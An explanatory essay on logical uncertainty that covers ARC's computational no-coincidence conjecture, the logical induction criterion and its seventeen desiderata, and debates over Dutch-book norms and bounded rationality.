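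Christiano and colleagues express the idea as a condition on estimators. If a sentence of L bits is true, then whatever arguments have lowered its probability, some further argument should raise it back to at least about ε·2^(−L), for a fixed ε > 0. This closely resembles the lower bound on a logical inductor's belief in an unrefuted sentence. An estimator could meet the condition by keeping some belief in every unrefuted sentence, as a logical inductor does, but they consider that trivial. They want the existence of an argument for each truth to be the reason a deductive estimator meets the condition.

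The Alignment Research Center's post *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits. A reversible circuit takes 3n bits and scrambles them in a way that can be undone. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, there are about a million such inputs, and each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of producing such an output. We would expect about 1,024 of them to do so, and the chance that none does is about 10^(−445).

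Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture says that a fast checking program exists with these two features:

- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the program accept the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would imply that every statement of this kind has a short proof, which complexity theorists generally doubt. At 99%, the program can accept a few circuits that only look as if they should have the property. According to the post, the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms, because a proof would have to rule out pure coincidence.

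Finding a good formal statement took several attempts. An earlier version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, but a program could check that well enough by trying a few inputs, without any explanation. The present version avoids this problem, though according to the post, someone may find another trivial solution. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, suggest using random neural networks instead of circuits. They prove that very wide networks have nearly independent outputs when the function applied at each neuron averages to zero over normally distributed inputs.

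A coincidence needs an explanation only if it is too unlikely for the length of its description. Jacob Hilton of ARC points out that 10 bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each should occur 1% of the time, we should expect about ten of them to occur.

### Where the work stands

ARC has since turned to a more limited goal. Under its "matching sampling principle", for any type of computation, some estimator that works from the computation's structure should do at least as well as running the computation on random inputs, on average over random examples of that type. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's account from 2026, reports an algorithm that achieves this for simple neural networks with random weights. The algorithm uses cumulant propagation to estimate a network's average output, and needs less computation than sampling for the same average error.

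This is progress on estimation, but the presumption of independence should work best on random networks. Training adds structure to a network, and someone must then supply arguments that describe that structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in the same account that it lacks "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". It suggests, as a guess, describing structure with a series of programs, from short, slow ones to longer, fast ones. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its algorithm for random networks.

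Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm, LIA, and prove that it meets their criterion for every deductive process. Heuristic estimation has algorithms for special problems, but no known general estimator satisfies all six rules, and there is no proof that one exists. The rules about irrelevance and independence are not yet precise, so the claim that such an estimator exists can't yet be stated exactly.

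## What would count as solving logical uncertainty

Although logical induction has an exact criterion and an algorithm that meets it, people still disagree about whether it solves the problem of logical uncertainty. Part of the disagreement arises because the phrase covers at least three different goals:

- A model: a consistent mathematical description of a reasoner who doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows.
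- A norm: a standard for which beliefs are rational for a limited reasoner at a given moment.
- A method: a procedure that people or computers can use to get good probabilities for mathematical claims.

### A model of a limited reasoner

The argument that logical induction supplies a model of logical uncertainty has three premises. The first is that probability theory can't describe a reasoner who is unsure about theorems. The second is that a logical inductor can be unsure about them on any given day. The third is that the definition of a logical inductor is consistent, because LIA satisfies it. The second and third are mathematical facts, so any objection has to concern the first.

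The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, recommended the logical induction paper to anyone who had wondered how a Bayesian could bet on an unproved conjecture. In the comments, Matt Leifer replied that logical omniscience was a "pseudo problem". The usual Dutch-book argument requires a rational agent to refuse any bet that is sure to lose, and Leifer changed this to any bet that the agent believes is sure to lose. A mathematician who hasn't worked out whether a sentence is a theorem can then bet against it without being irrational.

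Leifer treats relations between events in the same way. Someone betting on the color of the next car may assume that "red" and "green" exclude each other, and so add their probabilities. If the next car is red with green stripes, the assumption was wrong, but the bets were still rational.

This does remove the contradiction, but the resulting model requires very little. If a reasoner never notices that two sentences exclude each other, Leifer's rule lets it give both a probability of 90% forever. A logical inductor eventually has to notice the conflict if an efficient trader can. So the first premise is too strong as stated, but logical induction still adds a requirement to learn, which Leifer's rule lacks.

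Another commenter, Corey, defended the premise with Cox's theorem, which shows that extending ordinary logic to degrees of plausibility, under a few fairly reasonable conditions, yields probability theory. Corey pointed out that this approach leads back to logical omniscience.

Another question is how limited the modeled reasoner is. Garrabrant and colleagues expected that logical inductors could already replace logically omniscient agents in theoretical work on game theory and economics. In the discussion of Yuan's post, John Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, which accounts for the time and other resources that reasoning uses. Logical induction does not account for these. Nate Soares, a coauthor of the paper, replied that it gives a model of a "finite-but-large reasoner". That description seems right. The model suits theoretical work that drops the assumption of logical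 omniscience, but not work on how an agent should use limited time.

### The seventeen desiderata

Garrabrant and colleagues count the first twelve of their seventeen desiderata as met. The table separates those that hold outright from those that hold only in the limit.

| | Desideratum | Status for LIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program can compute the probabilities | Met |
| 2 | The limiting beliefs are coherent | Met, though it concerns only the limit |
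| 3 | Beliefs are approximately coherent before the proofs arrive | Only in the limit |
| 4 | Probabilities match the frequency of similar truths | Only in the limit |
| 5 | Claims given probability p are true a fraction p of the time | Only in the limit, with conditions |
| 6 | No certainty without proof | Only in the limit |
| 7 | Positive probability for every consistent theory that a program can list | Only in the limit |
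| 8 | Predictions at least match the universal semimeasure, up to a constant factor | Only in the limit |
| 9 | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Only in the limit |
| 10 | Introspection: the reasoner knows what it believes | Only in the limit |
| 11 | Self-trust: it expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Only in the limit |
| 12 | No practical Dutch book | Met as the authors define it, which allows any finite loss |
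| 13 | Belief in a universal claim approaches certainty as its instances are checked | Not met, and incompatible with 1 and 2 |
| 14 | The algorithm is fast enough to use | Not met |
| 15 | It can concentrate on claims that matter for a decision | Not met |
| 16 | It answers counterpossible questions sensibly | No guarantee |
| 17 | Old evidence can support a new theory | Met only in a weak sense |

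Only the first desideratum guarantees anything about the prices on a particular day, and it guarantees only that a program can calculate them.

The last row may be a little harsh. In the comments on Yuan's post, David Corfield gave an example of old evidence in mathematics. You have worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and are 50% sure of it. A friend then points out that the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring when the height is zero. You already knew the area of a ring, but not that your formula agreed with it. If you had put a 10% probability on the formula being wrong and still passing this test, your confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

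A logical inductor can assign a probability to the claim that the formula passes the test, so it can represent this kind of update, but not how someone came up with the formula.

### Can a list of intuitions define a solution?

"Logical Induction" lists what a good reasoner should do because, in the study of logical uncertainty, "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Researchers commonly make such lists and look for patterns and conflicts in them.

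The list can't define success, because no reasoner can satisfy every item and the list doesn't indicate which ones to give up. Some items are also doubtful. The introspection requirement goes back to Jaakko Hintikka in 1962, but "Logical Induction" leaves open whether it is desirable. A reasoner might reasonably know something without knowing that it knows it, and it's unclear how many levels of such knowledge to require.

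The better argument for the list is that desiderata 2 to 11 all follow from one criterion, even though different people proposed the items for different reasons over many decades. I. J. Good asked for approximate coherence in 1950, and Leonard Savage discussed the digits of π in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the criterion to avoiding Dutch books, from which many good properties of Bayesian probability follow.

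This is real evidence that the criterion isn't an arbitrary piece of mathematics, but it is weaker than a count of twelve out of seventeen suggests, because the authors chose both the desiderata and their formal versions. To test how demanding the formal versions are, suppose we set all of LIA's prices to 0 for the first 10^100 days. Changes on finitely many days don't matter, so the altered market gets the same mark as LIA in every row of the table. Yet nobody would call it a good reasoner during those days. The formal versions therefore leave out something that the informal desiderata require.

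### The Dutch-book argument as a norm

An online reference entry that Abram Demski helped write sums up the standard behind Garrabrant and colleagues' theory by describing good beliefs as "computationally difficult to win bets against". As an argument about what a reasoner should believe now, it goes like this:

1. A reasoner's probabilities are prices at which it would accept bets.
2. If a fast bookie who risks a limited amount can win unlimited money at those prices, the reasoner is irrational.
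3. So a rational reasoner's prices meet the logical induction criterion.
4. So the criterion determines which prices are rational today.

The second premise needs some defense, because it isn't irrational to lose to someone with inside information, such as a bookie who has already seen the result of a horse race. The defense is that anyone can find a logical fact by doing the calculation, including the reasoner. This applies to LIA, which has far more computing power than its traders, but not to a person betting against a supercomputer. Moreover, no polynomial-time reasoner can be safe from all polynomial-time traders. The premise is therefore plausible only for bookies with less computing power than the reasoner.

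The step from 3 to 4 is the weakest. Suppose a reasoner prices ten sentences, which state that a distant digit of π is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Here are three ways to do it:

| Prices | Sure loss today | Does the criterion allow it today? | Does it allow it every day, for new unpredictable digits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cents for each digit | $8 | Yes | No |
| 91 cents for 7, 1 cent for each other digit | None | Yes | No |
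| 10 cents for each digit | None | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, a bookie sells the reasoner one share of each sentence for $9 in total and later pays out $1. The bookie can find this bet just by adding up the prices. The classical Dutch-book argument rules out these prices immediately, but it doesn't rule out those in the second row, which add up to $1. The logical induction criterion rules out both, but only if the reasoner continues in the same way forever.

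So neither argument explains what is wrong with being 91% sure of a 7 today. Yet Garrabrant and colleagues rely on the intuition that such confidence is wrong when they introduce desideratum 4. They write that they would be suspicious of someone who was almost sure, for no reason, that the digit in position 10^100 was a 9.

The logical induction criterion can't show that today's prices are rational, even if we judge the method that produces them instead of each price separately. The criterion only constrains a method's long-run behavior, so a market that prices every sentence at 0 for the first 10^100 days can still meet it. If meeting the criterion made a method's prices rational, those prices of 0 would be rational too. To exclude this market, we would need a way to rank the methods that meet the criterion, and the criterion doesn't provide one.

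### Is a norm for today possible?

Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory can tell us how best to use ten hours on a particular computer, or at what odds to bet on a conjecture with a colleague ("such a theory cannot exist"). Their own theory requires agents to learn to bet at even odds on unpredictable binary digits of π, but not to do so from the start.

That passage contains no proof of this, and the known impossibility results support only part of it. No program can be close to the truth about every theorem by a computable deadline. But a norm for today's probabilities doesn't have to guarantee that they are close to the truth. Under such a norm, 10% could be a reasonable probability that the digit is a 7 for someone who can't compute it and has found no pattern, even if it turns out to be a 7. None of the impossibility results rules out a norm of this kind.

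One candidate is bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and others developed in the 1990s. An agent's program is boundedly optimal if it does best among the programs its machine can run. This definition applies even to an agent with only ten hours on a particular computer. However, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, it moves the problem from the agent to its designer, who has to work out which program is best. That may be a much harder mathematical question than the one the agent faces.

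Another approach is to look for axioms. In seminar slides from 2016, Andrew Critch, who wrote "Logical Induction" with Garrabrant and colleagues, compared theories of rational choice, probability and logical uncertainty. For the first two, a short set of axioms is enough to pick out the right kind of agent. Critch put three question marks where the axioms for logical uncertainty would go. A full answer would be a theorem showing that anyone who accepts a few plausible conditions on belief must be a logical inductor. The logical induction criterion can't replace those conditions, because the question is whether to accept the criterion.

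Philosophers have also proposed norms that don't mention bets. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, argues that a degree of belief is rational if it rests on reasoning that follows plausible rules. This applies to logical truths too, so nobody has to be certain of them immediately. By this standard, the belief in the second row of the table is already irrational on the day the reasoner holds it, because the reasoner has no argument for favoring 7. The difficulty is then in choosing the rules, which researchers working on heuristic estimators have found hard to state exactly.

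In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring conclude that there is still no satisfying way to avoid logical omniscience within a Bayesian framework, and that some proposals only replace it with another idealization. A version of that complaint applies to logical induction. Its reasoner doesn't know every theorem today, but it has unlimited days to learn them, and the logical induction criterion applies only to the whole infinite sequence of its beliefs.

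### A usable method

The argument for logical induction is that an ideal algorithm like LIA can lead to a practical one, even though LIA itself is impractical. The weak premise is that an algorithm's good behavior in the limit suggests it will behave well soon.

A defender in the discussion of *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* called the paper's result an existence proof and compared it with a theorem from machine learning. Under that theorem, picking the rule with the fewest errors on the training data works well if the set of possible rules isn't too rich. For neural networks, finding that rule is computationally intractable. Engineers use gradient descent instead, and it works, although nobody fully understands why. The defender expected that there would also be efficient algorithms related to logical induction.

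Another commenter found this unconvincing. Suppose mathematicians know that a problem has no fast algorithm. No one would take very seriously an argument that a slow algorithm for it will probably be fast in practice. The commenter thought logical induction was in a similar position, but with computability as the obstacle instead of speed, because no program can calculate how long to wait for accurate prices. Its other properties might still make the early prices worth trusting, but there is also no bound on how long those properties take to hold.

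The defender answered that any learner, including a human brain, takes longer to notice a complicated pattern than a simple one. If two hypotheses agree until some very late date, no evidence before then can separate them. That is a good reply to anyone who wants one deadline for every pattern. But the comparison with machine learning still fails, because the theorem there also gives a number of examples that is enough for a given accuracy. The critic's analogy goes too far as well, since the impossibility result covers all theorems at once and a useful method might handle only a narrow class.

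The two sides in that exchange disagreed largely because they had different goals, and both can be right. Rob, the original critic, wanted the criterion to pick out algorithms that behave well at a finite time. The defender cared about whether the theorems were a valuable discovery and said the paper's verbal arguments didn't matter.

### What supporters and skeptics have claimed

Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the criterion accounts for part of good reasoning about logic and is a first step towards models of rational behavior for agents that reason about themselves. MIRI's announcement of September 12, 2016, *New paper*, sounds more confident. It says that, roughly speaking, the algorithm learns to respect any logical or statistical pattern that can be described in polynomial time. That is accurate for the long run, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about a reasoner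 they might one day use.

Later that month, Soares commented on Yuan's post that he was "pretty hopeful" the work would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality. He listed questions such a theory would still have to answer, including which computations to run and how agents with limited reasoning should play games against one another.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda that Critch co-wrote, credits the 2016 paper with only "some effort" to resolve the difficulties and says that improving the model would be progress on bounded rationality. It also says that a finished theory should predict the results of some machine learning experiments well enough to make running them unnecessary. Logical induction is far from meeting this standard, since it makes no prediction about any particular day.

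Some forum discussions contain a more radical view, that logic is already the perfect theory of logical uncertainty. A reasoner with unlimited time would prove or refute each claim and have no need for probabilities. On this view, the remaining work is approximation, which is messy and also needed for ordinary uncertainty. For example, we trust a weather forecaster who has been right for ten years without first listing every way the forecasts might work.

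A solution to logical uncertainty may not give one correct probability for a digit of π. It can still be precise, since "Logical Induction" proves exact theorems about approximate reasoning. Logic alone isn't a complete theory even for a reasoner with unlimited time, because it assigns no probability to undecidable sentences.
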